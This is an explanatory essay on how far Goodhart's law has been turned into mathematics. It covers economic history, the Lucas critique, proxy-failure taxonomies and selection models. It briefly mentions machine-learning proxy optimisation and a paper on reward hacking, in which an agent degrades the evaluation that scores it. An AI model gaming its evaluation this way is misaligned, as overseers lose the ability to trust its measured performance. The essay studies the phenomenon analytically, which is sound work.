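# Goodhart's law in mathematical form: what has been proved and what remains informal

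## What Goodhart's law says and what a theorem about it must specify

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who coined the phrase in 1975 while working at the Bank of England, in reference to the money supply. Others have since applied it to exam results, crime statistics, citation counts and machine learning, where engineers train a system to score well on a measure that stands in for what they want. In recent years a few researchers have tried to turn the saying into theorems. The first difficulty is that it has several wordings that differ in meaning.

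### The wordings

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He had noticed that the money-supply measures central banks chose as targets were the ones whose link to national income broke down worst. McIntyre's web page on the law (2000) locates it on page 96 of Goodhart's book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. In a retrospective note, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis.

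The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited Hoskin, who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this Goodhart's law. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

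The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar idea separately. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, sets out what he called pessimistic laws. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate while making justice worse.

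Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees and adds that the two men noticed the problem independently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say only that Campbell's claim to priority is arguable.

### Three different claims

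In his sentence, Goodhart claims that a relationship that used to hold between two quantities stops holding under pressure. He makes no claim there about whether anyone ends up worse off.

Strathern's sentence is about usefulness, and a measure can stop being useful even if what it measures has not declined. If every student works harder and gets an upper second, an employer can no longer tell them apart by degree class, though they may well all know more than their predecessors did.

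Campbell's second law is about the goal itself getting worse, and many people now use Goodhart's name for this. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as the point where further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", which combines two quite different results. Two looser descriptions omit the target and attribute the damage to measurement alone. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry from an open-science training network, defines the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares the law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

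Hoskin's claim about "every" measure is also false if read as mathematics. If a measure always equals twice the goal, for example, raising the measure always raises the goal. Every theorem in this area therefore has to add premises, and the theorems are interesting mostly for which premises they add.

### Goal, proxy and error

Suppose the head of a research fund wants to pay for good science. She cannot observe quality directly, so she ranks papers by citations. Let G be the goal, here a paper's quality, and let M be the measure or proxy, here its citation score on the same scale. The error is ξ = M − G. A paper of quality 60 on a fashionable topic might score 75, an error of 15, while a paper of quality 70 on an unfashionable topic scores 65, an error of −5. She funds the first paper because its score is higher, even though the second is better.

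The equation M = G + ξ holds for any goal and any measure, because ξ is just whatever is left over. It assumes nothing. All the content comes from what one goes on to assume about ξ, which need not be random noise; a ring of authors who cite each other is also part of the error. The letters are those of Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. (Anyone who looks up their paper will find the sign the other way round at one point in the set-up. Their theorems use M = G + ξ.)

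Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1, a higher citation score always goes with proportionally higher quality, and at 0 the line through the points is flat. A conditional expectation is an average over the cases that meet a condition. For example, E[G | M > m] is the average quality of the papers whose citation score exceeds m. The fund head should mostly care about this average, since it is the quality she gets for her money. She needs the correlation among the papers above m only to decide whether their scores are worth looking at again.

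The tail of a distribution is the part far from the middle, and it is called light or heavy depending on how fast the probability of extreme values falls. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, the probability falls at least exponentially fast. For an exponential distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), going from 10 to 20 divides that chance by about 22,000. In a heavy-tailed distribution the chance falls more slowly than any exponential. For a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², going from 10 to 20 divides it by four. If the errors in citation scores are heavy-tailed, a paper with an extremely high score may well have it because of a very large error.

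A policy is a rule, possibly random, for what to do in each situation. The base policy is the one an agent starts from before anyone optimises the proxy. If the fund head used to draw one paper out of 100 by lot, that was her base policy. KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from a base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each option, then average those logarithms using the new policy's probabilities. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If she now draws by lot among only the ten most-cited papers, each of them is ten times likelier than before and the divergence is log 10, about 2.3. If she always takes the most-cited paper, it is log 100, about 4.6. Researchers use the divergence as a penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point.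 The formula doesn't include G, so a small change in policy can in principle still be bad.

### Four things to fix

A theorem about the fund head's problem must first specify her set of options, which could be the 100 papers already on her desk or every paper anyone could write. If the set is finite, she can do no worse than the worst paper in it. Harm can be unbounded only if the set is infinite and there is no limit to how bad its options can be. Widening the set also makes it easier to prove that it contains a terrible option with a high score, but that proof is then weaker evidence that she will choose such an option.

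A theorem must also specify how the optimisation works. Majka and El-Mhamdi model it by conditioning on M > m and letting m grow. Other models take the best of n random draws, the single highest-scoring option, or a policy that maximises its score minus a KL penalty. These models are not interchangeable. Conditioning selects from a fixed population, so nobody in the model reacts to being scored. Goodhart's own explanation was that people who face a new control adjust their behaviour to meet it. Authors who start writing for citations change the population itself, and a theorem about selection from a fixed population does not cover that change.

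The relation between goal and proxy before selection matters just as much, and a high correlation is much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 999 papers have citation scores exactly equal to their quality, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one fraudulent paper has quality 0 and a score of 110. The correlation across all 1,000 is about 0.99. The fraud barely lowers the average quality of the top hundred papers, but a funder who picks only the top scorer gets a paper of quality 0.

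A common way to decide whether to allow such cases is to assume that ξ is independent of G, so that a paper's quality gives no information about its error. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. When the goal and the error are both normal, they find that dependence between them does not change the kind of outcome. When the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, they construct a dependence in which large errors occur mainly with small values of the goal, and the average goal falls to its minimum. Something similar could happen with citations if authors who spend more time on publicity spend less in the laboratory.

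That leaves the question of which outcome counts as failure.

### Grades of failure

Loss of correlation is the mildest. Among the options that survive selection, M no longer predicts G, though the goal may still be rising. Let G and ξ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These are the values one gets:

| Papers kept | Correlation of M and G among them | Average goal |
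|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.22 | 2.80 |

As selection tightens, the survivors get steadily better, but the measure gets worse at ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in the normal case the correlation goes to zero in the limit. The measure has then failed by Strathern's wording, although the fund head has no complaint because the survivors are still improving.

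The other grades concern the goal. A plateau means more pressure raises M but no longer raises G. A reversal means more pressure lowers G from an earlier peak, though not necessarily below its value before any optimisation. Net harm means G ends below that initial value, and the harm is unbounded if pressure can drive G arbitrarily low. The curves below are invented examples in which t is the amount of pressure, G starts at 0, and M rises with t throughout.

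| Outcome | Average goal | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | the smaller of t and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal | 2t/(1 + t²) | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Net harm | (2t − t²)/(1 + t²) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| Unbounded harm | 2t − t² | 0 | 1 | −3 | −80 |

At t = 1 all four rows look like success, and someone who stopped there could not tell from the average goal which row she was in. The practical advice depends greatly on the row. On a plateau, extra pressure only wastes effort. After a reversal, she should go back to the peak if she can find it, but even blind optimisation leaves her better off than not having started. In the net-harm row, she would eventually have done better to choose at random, but the loss never exceeds 1, whereas in the last row it has no limit.

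Majka and El-Mhamdi have their own names for the outcomes. "Benign" means that the correlation goes to zero but the goal still climbs to its maximum. "Weak" means that the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, which covers a plateau, a reversal and net harm alike. (In earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, "weak" meant the loss of correlation.) "Strong" means that the goal goes to its minimum. In the example they prove it for, the goal averages 1 before selection and cannot go below 0, so the average can fall by at most 1. In the terms above, this is bounded net harm. The categories also overlap. The normal example in the first table is benign, but it also satisfies "no Goodhart", which requires that the correlation stay positive and the goal reach its maximum, because its correlation stays positive as it approaches zero. None of this affects their proofs, but readers need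 to know the goal's minimum to tell how much harm a "strong" result implies.

### Theorems, fitted curves, classifications and maxims

A theorem follows from its stated premises, whatever the data look like. To fit a curve, someone measures the goal at several levels of pressure, chooses a formula with a suitable shape, and adjusts its constants until the curve passes near the points. The reversal formula in the table might fit ten measurements closely and be wrong about the eleventh, but the ten would still be good evidence about the range they cover.

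Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by mechanism. This helps people notice that two cases differ, but it does not specify when each failure will occur or how bad it will be. Majka and El-Mhamdi find the classification useful for separating cases but note that it does not fully formalise the problem.

Goodhart, Hoskin, Strathern and Campbell each stated a maxim. Campbell supported his with cases that he took seriously but called mostly anecdotal. A maxim can be good advice without specifying what a proof needs: the options, the kind of optimisation, and how the goal and proxy were related beforehand. Often it doesn't specify the outcome either. A theorem supplies these by assumption, but the assumptions may not hold in practice. The fund head can rely on a result proved for normal errors only if the errors in citation counts are close enough to normal, which she would have to check using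 citation data.

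## Monetary policy, the Lucas critique and regularities that break under control

Goodhart wrote his sentence after the money-demand equations he had helped to develop stopped working. These equations estimate how much money people and firms want to hold, given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. A central bank with a reliable money-demand equation can work out which interest rate will give it the money supply it wants. Economists at the Bank of England began estimating such equations in the late 1960s. Goodhart and Crockett published some of the Bank's early estimates in *The importance of money* in 1970, and by March 1972 a colleague had concluded that the equations were accurate enough to guide policy.

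The story involves two measures of money. M1 is cash plus deposits that customers can withdraw at once. M3 also includes time deposits, which customers leave in the bank for a period in return for interest. (The M here stands for money, and has nothing to do with the proxy M.)

### The equation that stopped forecasting

Until September 1971, the British authorities capped bank lending, and the big clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest they paid on deposits. A reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both, and the authorities then meant to control money through interest rates. The historian Needham recounts in *The 1981 Budget* that in March 1972 the Bank and the Treasury set a target of 20% for M3 growth over the coming financial year. Using the Bank's equations, they had calculated that this much growth was needed to accommodate the Budget without a significant rise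 in interest rates. M3 grew by 27%. By December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy, it had grown by 72%.

M3 could have overshot its target even if the equation was right, because the prime minister, Edward Heath, disliked raising interest rates. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank paper by Hacche, avoids this problem by making forecasts from the incomes, prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Hacche estimated equations on data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then forecast each of the next ten quarters. His M3 forecasts were too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight, the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen in about one quarter in twenty if the equation still holds. Only two of his ten M1 forecasts missed by that much.

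Hacche blamed the banks for most of the failure. After the cartel ended, the clearing banks bid for large deposits and began issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank. This made M3 more attractive to hold. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. At times a large company could borrow from its bank at a lower rate than the money market paid on deposits, so it could profit by depositing borrowed money. This added to M3 without anyone producing or buying anything. Most of this had little effect on M1, which contains no time deposits.

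No equation estimated on the earlier data could have allowed for this. Goodhart (2014) points out in *Competition and Credit Control* that the cartel had kept the relative pattern of interest rates fixed for decades, so nobody had seen what would happen when it shifted. He had worried about this beforehand, and in an internal note of October 1969 he argued for keeping a limit on the rates banks could offer.

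The economists Artis and Lewis argued instead that people's demand for money had not shifted, and that in 1972–73 there was more money than they wanted to hold. Hacche replied that a general excess should have shown up in M1 too. He also asked how it could have arisen, given that the Bank influenced the quantity of money through interest rates rather than setting it directly. His own M3 equation fitted better when he re-estimated it with the interest rate on certificates of deposit included, but this is weaker support for his explanation than it appears, because he had tried four versions of that variable and picked one partly for how well it forecast.

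This only partly supports Goodhart's sentence. The Bank targeted M3, and the M3 equation did fail worse than the M1 equation. But the M3 equation was already failing in the last quarter of 1971, before officials had chosen the 20% target, and they never published that target, so the banks can hardly have been reacting to it. Banks and companies were reacting to new rules and new interest rates. The regularity had been estimated under one system of control, and it failed after the authorities replaced that system with another. It is hard to tell from these data whether targeting M3 did any damage of its own.

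### A remark, and which paper it is in

Goodhart meant the sentence as a joke, and he supplied the name "Goodhart's Law" himself. In his retrospective note, *Goodhart's law*, he contrasts it with the Lucas critique, which did have an analysis behind it. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which its author quotes in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for this one line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Needham describes the law as a reflection on the painful failure to control M3 rather than as abstract theorising. These accounts are compatible, because the sentence had evidence behind it even though Goodhart did not derive it from anything.

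Citations differ on where Goodhart's sentence appeared, because two of his papers date from 1975. It is in *Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience*, published in a conference volume of the Reserve Bank of Australia and reprinted in 1984 in his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. Goodhart himself refers readers to the reprint. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) places the sentence on page 96 of the reprint, and McIntyre gives the same page. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving*, a blog post about hospital waiting lists, cites the other paper, *Monetary Relationships*.

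The wording of the law varies even between writers who cite the same page, so the original is worth checking. In *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, the law is that when a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". Goodhart wrote that it "will tend to collapse". A single regularity that survives control refutes the stronger version but not Goodhart's. His version is hard to test because he does not say how strong the tendency is or when to expect it.

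### Lucas's supply model

In *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), the American economist Robert Lucas set out a model that explains why a link between inflation and output might weaken when a government tries to exploit it.

In a hypothetical economy, each of many producers sees the price of her own product but not the general price level. When her price rises, she has to guess why. If customers want more of her product in particular, she should produce more. If all prices are rising together, she should not, because her costs are rising too.

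Measure everything in logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages. Her price is p + z, where p is the general price level and z is her relative price. Before looking, she expects p to equal p̄, with variance σ², and she expects z to be zero, with variance τ². The two are independent and normally distributed. She sees only that her price differs from p̄ by some amount, and her best estimate of z is a fixed share of that amount:

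E[z | her price] = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (her price − p̄)

The share is the fraction of the variation in her price that usually comes from relative prices. If general prices hardly ever move, σ² is small and she treats almost any rise as a rise in the relative price of her own product. If general prices vary a lot, she attributes most of the rise to inflation.

Suppose she raises output one for one with her estimate of z. (Lucas allows for any fixed response, which multiplies the slope by a constant.) Now average over all producers. The relative prices cancel out, since some are up and others down, and what is left is

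output − normal output = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (p − p̄)

When the general price level is higher than people expected, output rises because each producer mistakes part of the inflation for demand for her own goods. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 1, the slope is 1/2, so a price level 4% above expectations raises output by 2%.

Suppose a government notices this and starts producing bursts of inflation to raise output, which raises the variance of general prices from 1 to 9. The slope becomes 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The same 4% surprise then raises output by only 0.4%, a fifth of what the old data suggested. If the government chose steady inflation instead, producers would come to expect it, p̄ would rise along with p, and output would not change.

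Lucas tested the idea with data from eighteen countries for 1951–67. In the United States, where prices were fairly stable, extra spending went largely into output at first, while in Argentina, where prices were very volatile, it went into prices. This fits the model, but Argentina and Paraguay were the only countries in the sample with such volatile prices, so the contrast depends heavily on two cases.

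### The critique of 1976

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Lucas made the argument general. Economists advising governments used models of the form

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of coefficients estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put different values of x into the model and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ partly describes people's decisions, and that people decide with an eye to what they expect the government to do. If λ stands for the government's policy rule, the coefficients are really θ(λ), and a new rule brings new coefficients. Uneasy Money's *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*, a blog post on a later paper by Lucas and Thomas Sargent, likewise describes the estimated coefficients as dependent on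 what people expect under the policies in force.

Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. People tend to spend most of a rise in income they expect to last and save most of a windfall. Suppose past tax cuts were permanent, and economists estimated from them that households spend 90p of each extra pound. A government that used this figure to plan a one-off rebate might find that households spent only 20p of each pound.

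The critique shows that it is unjustified to assume θ stays fixed when policy changes. It does not show that θ changes whenever policy does, or by how much. That requires a model of the people involved, which may make the change quite predictable. In the supply model, an economist who knew τ² and σ² could have told the government in advance that the slope would fall to 0.1. The same formula gives the slope before and after the policy change, and only the slope's value differs.

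### Control that hides a cause

A regularity can also vanish when nobody changes their behaviour at all. Let y be something an authority wants to keep steady, such as inflation measured from its target, and let x be its instrument. Suppose

y = βx + v

where β is not zero and v is a disturbance that the authority can see. If it sets x = −v/β, then y = −v + v = 0 whatever v is. The instrument moves constantly and y never moves, so their covariance is zero. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined, since y has no variance. If we add a second disturbance u that the authority cannot see and that is independent of v, then y = u and the correlation is exactly zero.)

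Someone who looked only at the data would conclude that x has no effect on y. In a house with a thermostat, for example, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days but the room stays at 20 degrees, so fuel use is uncorrelated with room temperature. John Kareken and Robert Solow made this point about monetary policy in 1963, well before Goodhart stated his law.

Partial control can be even more misleading. Let β = 1 and suppose the authority offsets only half of each disturbance, so that x = −v/2. Then y = x + v = v/2, which equals −x. The correlation between x and y is therefore −1, although raising x with v held fixed raises y.

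The same thing happens when an authority succeeds in holding a proxy constant. If M always equals c, then G = c − ξ, and all remaining variation in the goal comes from the error. M no longer predicts G because M no longer varies. This loss of correlation is not by itself evidence of harm, and in the thermostat case it is a sign that the control works.

### Forecasts as targets

Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied a different difficulty in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Private forecasters may know things that a central bank doesn't, so some economists had suggested that the bank could adjust policy until the private forecast of inflation equalled its target.

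A stripped-down example (much simpler than their model) shows the problem. Measure inflation from its target, and let it equal s − x, where s is a shock that forecasters can see and the bank cannot, and x is how much the bank tightens policy. The bank sees only the forecast f and sets x = kf, so k is how strongly it responds. Forecasters know this, and so f = s − kf, which gives

f = s/(1 + k)

With k = 1 the bank removes half of the shock, and with k = 9 it removes nine-tenths. The forecast shrinks too, but the bank can still recover s by multiplying the forecast by 1 + k.

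Suppose the bank now insists that the forecast be exactly on target, f = 0, whatever the shock. It must then set x = 1 when s = 1 and x = −1 when s = −1. But if this policy worked, the forecast would be 0 in both cases, so the bank could not infer s from it and would not know which x to set.

Offsetting nearly all of s also has a drawback if the bank reads the forecast with even a small error. Suppose s has variance 1 and the reading error has variance 0.01. The bank multiplies the error by k along with the forecast, so the variance of inflation is 1/(1 + k)² + 0.01k².

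| Strength of response k | Variance of inflation around target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 4.00 |

A moderate response to the forecast makes inflation much less variable. A strong response loses most of that benefit, and at k = 20 inflation is four times as variable as it would be if the bank ignored the forecast.

Bernanke and Woodford used a dynamic model in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both demand and supply. In a rational expectations equilibrium, people forecast as well as their information allows, given the bank's policy, and the bank responds to those forecasts as its rule requires. Bernanke and Woodford proved that typically no such equilibrium exists when the bank strictly targets the forecast. They also found that looser rules that respond to forecasts are prone to having many equilibria, so the rule does not determine inflation. They advised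 that a central bank may use private forecasts as information but needs its own structural model of the economy.

### Why Lucas did not prove Goodhart's law

These are three separate mechanisms, so a proof of one does not prove the others. In the supply model, people change their behavior because policy has changed. In the control derivation, nobody has to react, and x affects y exactly as it did before. In Bernanke and Woodford's model, the forecasters are honest and competent throughout, but the bank's response removes the signal it was relying on.

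Economists nevertheless often conflate Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique. The Money Illusion's *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, an economist's blog post, calls the law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". In *Goodhart’s law*, Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the critique, namely that people subject to a new control have a reason to adjust to it, but that the law is rather more general. Authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own behaviour, or ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the figures. Lucas's supply model does not include this behaviour. If Goodhart is right about the scope of his law, Lucas could have proved at most a special case of it.

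Even the special case does not establish Goodhart's claim. When σ² rises from 1 to 9, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the relationship becomes much weaker but does not disappear. The slope reaches zero only in the limit as σ² grows without bound. A change of policy can also strengthen the regularity, as when a government that inherits σ² = 9 stabilises prices until σ² = 1 and raises the slope from 0.1 to 0.5. The model has no proxy either, because neither Lucas's producers nor his government treats the price level as a measure of output. It therefore cannot show whether a measure becomes unreliable when someone makes it a target.

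Lucas supports the narrower claim that a coefficient estimated under one policy may be wrong under another if the people whose decisions it reflects take policy into account. The M3 equation is a fairly good example, with banks and company treasurers in place of Lucas's producers.

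## The four-part classification of proxy failures and what it leaves unproved

The M3 equation failed because banks and companies reacted to new rules, but a proxy can also fail when nobody reacts. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2017) proposed "(at least) four" mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and gave a basketball example for each.

- Regressional: whoever selects for a proxy also selects for its error. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.
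- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy may occur in circumstances unlike the ordinary ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for purposes of their own. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

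Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper splits the four categories into subtypes and adds equations. In *New paper* (2018), on the website of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant described it as a write-up of his taxonomy, done with Manheim's help.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimiser's goal and "the proxy used for that goal". In their set-up, a regulator who cannot see G permits only those states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. They don't say how probable the states are, so there is no statistical relationship to collapse until somebody adds a distribution. Here is what they write in symbols for each subtype, with R for the regulator and A for another agent:

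| Class | Subtype | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | (only one) | M = G + normal(μ, σ²) |
| Extremal | Model insufficiency | M = G(s) + G′(s) |
| Extremal | Change in regime | G = M + x if M ≤ a; G = M + y if M > a |
| Causal | Shared cause; intermediary; metric manipulation | None (three diagrams) |
| Adversarial | Adversarial misalignment | None |
| Adversarial | Campbell's law | M_R = G_R + X; M_A = G_A · X |
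| Adversarial | Normal cobra effect | new G_A = old G_A + M_R |
| Adversarial | Non-causal cobra effect | new G_A = old G_A + M_R |

They have a few more equations for regulators who misunderstand what causes the metric, but they class those mistakes as regressional or extremal.

### Noise and extreme values

Manheim and Garrabrant conclude from the regressional equation that a point with a large M will probably have a large G and a large error, so G will be predictably smaller than M. This is right if G and the error are normal and independent of each other, but Manheim and Garrabrant don't state that the two are independent or give G a distribution. For example, if G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is −2G, then the error is also normal, as the equation requires. But M = G − 2G = −G, so a large M guarantees a small G.

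Suppose the score is the sum of the goal and independent noise, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average goal at a score of m is then m/2 both before and after selection, so by that measure the relationship between score and goal has not collapsed. Their correlation does fall among the survivors, which looks like the collapse in the definition, but it falls only because the surviving scores are closer together.

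They also call this effect unavoidable, on the grounds that goal and metric must come apart at extreme values whenever the metric is inexact. That is false as it stands. An exam might be off by up to five points for students whose true level is below 80 and exact for everyone else. It is inexact, but every score above 85 is right. A theorem needs the joint distribution of goal and error, and with that the size of the effect is a standard calculation. (Manheim's later post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* still calls regressional failure unavoidable under unconstrained optimisation, yet counts it among the mistakes people should be able to avoid, presumably by constraining the optimisation.)

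In the first kind of extremal failure, model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that works adequately in the range she observed. The paper never defines the G′ in its equation. It presumably stands for the error from simplifying, in which case the equation is again M = G + ξ and rules nothing out. The paper's verbal example is better. A low-degree polynomial fits because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and selection then moves to where they are large. Suppose G = s − s²/100 and the regulator uses M = s. Between s = 0 and s = 5, M and G differ by at most 0.25. But G peaks at 25 when s = 50 and falls back to zero at s = 100.

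In a change of regime, the relationship between M and G changes beyond some point, as when an instrument reads too low in winds above its design tolerance. If a = 100, x = 0 and y = −10 in the equation, G drops from 100 to about 90 as M passes 100, then rises one for one with M. Beyond M = 110, the regulator does better than at any point below the boundary. The correlation between G and M above the boundary is exactly 1. With constant x and y, the equation therefore describes a one-off loss, which does not meet the paper's definition of a Goodhart effect. A theorem that lets x and y vary has to specify how they do so.

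Garrabrant's post has a better example, which could be made into a theorem with little work. Let the goal G and the proxy M be positively correlated normal variables with mean 0, and discard every point outside a circle of radius r around the origin. Any remaining point with M > m has G between −√(r² − m²) and √(r² − m²), and both limits shrink to zero as m approaches r. However strong the correlation, the average goal therefore returns to 0, so the gain is reversed but there is no net harm. With r = 3, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 before the cut, the average goal is 0.80 at M = 1, 1.44 at M = 2, 1.28 at M = 2.5 and 0.58 at M = 2.9.

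### Changing things rather than selecting them

Causal failure can happen when the regulator intervenes in the world instead of choosing among existing cases. If she uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds many of them, they may alter the wind enough to invalidate the model.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions. In the first, the regulator acts on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skill and the scores on two tests become less correlated. In the second, she acts on a link in the chain from goal to metric. They give no example, but a drug that lowers a fever without curing the infection would be one. In the third, she sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

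A theorem here needs a causal graph, an equation for each variable in it, and a statement of which equation the regulator overrides. The proof can then be very short. If G causes M and no causal path leads from M back to G, overriding the equation for M leaves the equation for G unchanged, so G does not change and the plateau begins at the first step.

The definition fits this class badly. A teacher who adds ten points to every grade manipulates the metric without teaching anything, but grades still correlate with learning exactly as well as before. A regulator who fixes a shared cause at its best value removes the correlation that came from that cause, but the goal may end up higher than ever. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the overall outcome need not be worse in this case. Under Garrabrant's original test, which is more useful, causal failure goes away if one only selects cases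 with a high M instead of producing them.

### Agents with other goals

Adversarial failure requires a second actor. In an example of the subtype named after Campbell, an employer wants capable staff and ranks candidates by a test score, which is the sum of ability G_R and coaching X. Before the employer ranks them, a recruitment agency forwards only the candidates for whom the product of its fee G_A and X is largest. The employer therefore chooses from a pool of coached candidates who bring the agency high fees.

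Manheim and Garrabrant claim that when X is normal with mean μ, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all states and positively correlated among the states the regulator selects. But if G_A and X are independent, the covariance of G_A and M_A is μ times the variance of G_A, so they are uncorrelated over all states only if μ = 0. The equations also don't imply net harm by themselves. If ability is independent of fees and coaching, more able candidates are still more likely to clear any threshold, so the employer's recruits are on average at least as able as a random candidate. Garrabrant's 2017 post included the missing premise that the two sides depend on common resources and so have opposed goals.

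The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the number of cobras grew. In the paper's "normal" version, the agent changes what causes the metric, and in the non-causal version, the agent only applies selection pressure. Both versions have the same equation, which adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal. The equation applies equally well to a villager who hunts wild cobras, as the authorities intended.

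Proving that an incentive will backfire requires a game model that specifies who moves first, what each side knows, what each side gives up by taking each action, and what counts as an equilibrium. Such models exist for people who respond to a fixed score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contains two conjectures about an agent that degrades the evaluation itself, with supporting analysis but no proof.

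### Overlaps

Garrabrant counts "at least" four mechanisms, so there may be a fifth, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four often occur together. A single event can also fit more than one category. When a teacher alters grades, the failure is causal if she is the regulator, but according to a footnote in the paper, it is a different case if she is an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant also list the normal cobra effect under adversarial failure but describe it as a form of causal failure.

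This is hard to avoid because three of the classes describe how the relationship between proxy and goal breaks, while the fourth describes who broke it. In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critic raised this mixture of statistical and agent-based definitions as a possible problem, but has since mostly accepted it. The critic also considered "adversarial" too broad to be very useful and doubted that the original law was about regressional failure at all.

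Researchers who have a theorem can therefore choose its label fairly freely. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) gives a formula for how an agent's behaviour changes in response to a scoring rule and presents it as "a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart", but an agent who responds to a score for her own ends would usually count as adversarial under the 2018 definitions.

### A stronger law, by analogy

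The classification leaves open whether the goal ends up worse. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) claims in his "strong version" of Goodhart's law that if people optimise a target effectively, the thing it is supposed to measure "will grow worse", and much worse than if they had done nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not use "strong" to mean this kind of net harm.

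Sohl-Dickstein argues by analogy with overfitting. An engineer wants a model that does well on new data, but she can train it only on the data she has. At first the model improves on both, then only on the training data, and after that it often gets worse on new data. He extends this pattern to schools, elections and capitalism with examples he calls "possibly facile", and he offers no proof.

Sohl-Dickstein's own small experiment is hard to reconcile with the universal wording. He fitted three models to the same ten points. A model with 4 parameters was too weak to hit every point but approximated them smoothly. One with 10 hit them all but behaved wildly elsewhere. One with 10,000 hit them all and was smooth in between, so the wild behaviour did not come from the most capable optimiser. He therefore lists greater capacity among his remedies. He also points out that selecting on an error-prone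 score explains why the gap between M and G grows, but not why G should fall.

### Building a case in which optimisation hurts

Wentworth, in *Constructing Goodhart*, looked for a simple model in which optimising something close to the goal is worse than not optimising at all, and found this "surprisingly non-trivial". Adding random error to the goal is not enough, because under a wide range of assumptions, optimising the noisy score harder still improves the goal on average.

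He used the old story of a Soviet nail factory whose superiors judge it by the number of nails it makes. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, since in his model machines affect the nails' value only by changing how many are made. It is not a good proxy for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails but also smaller ones.

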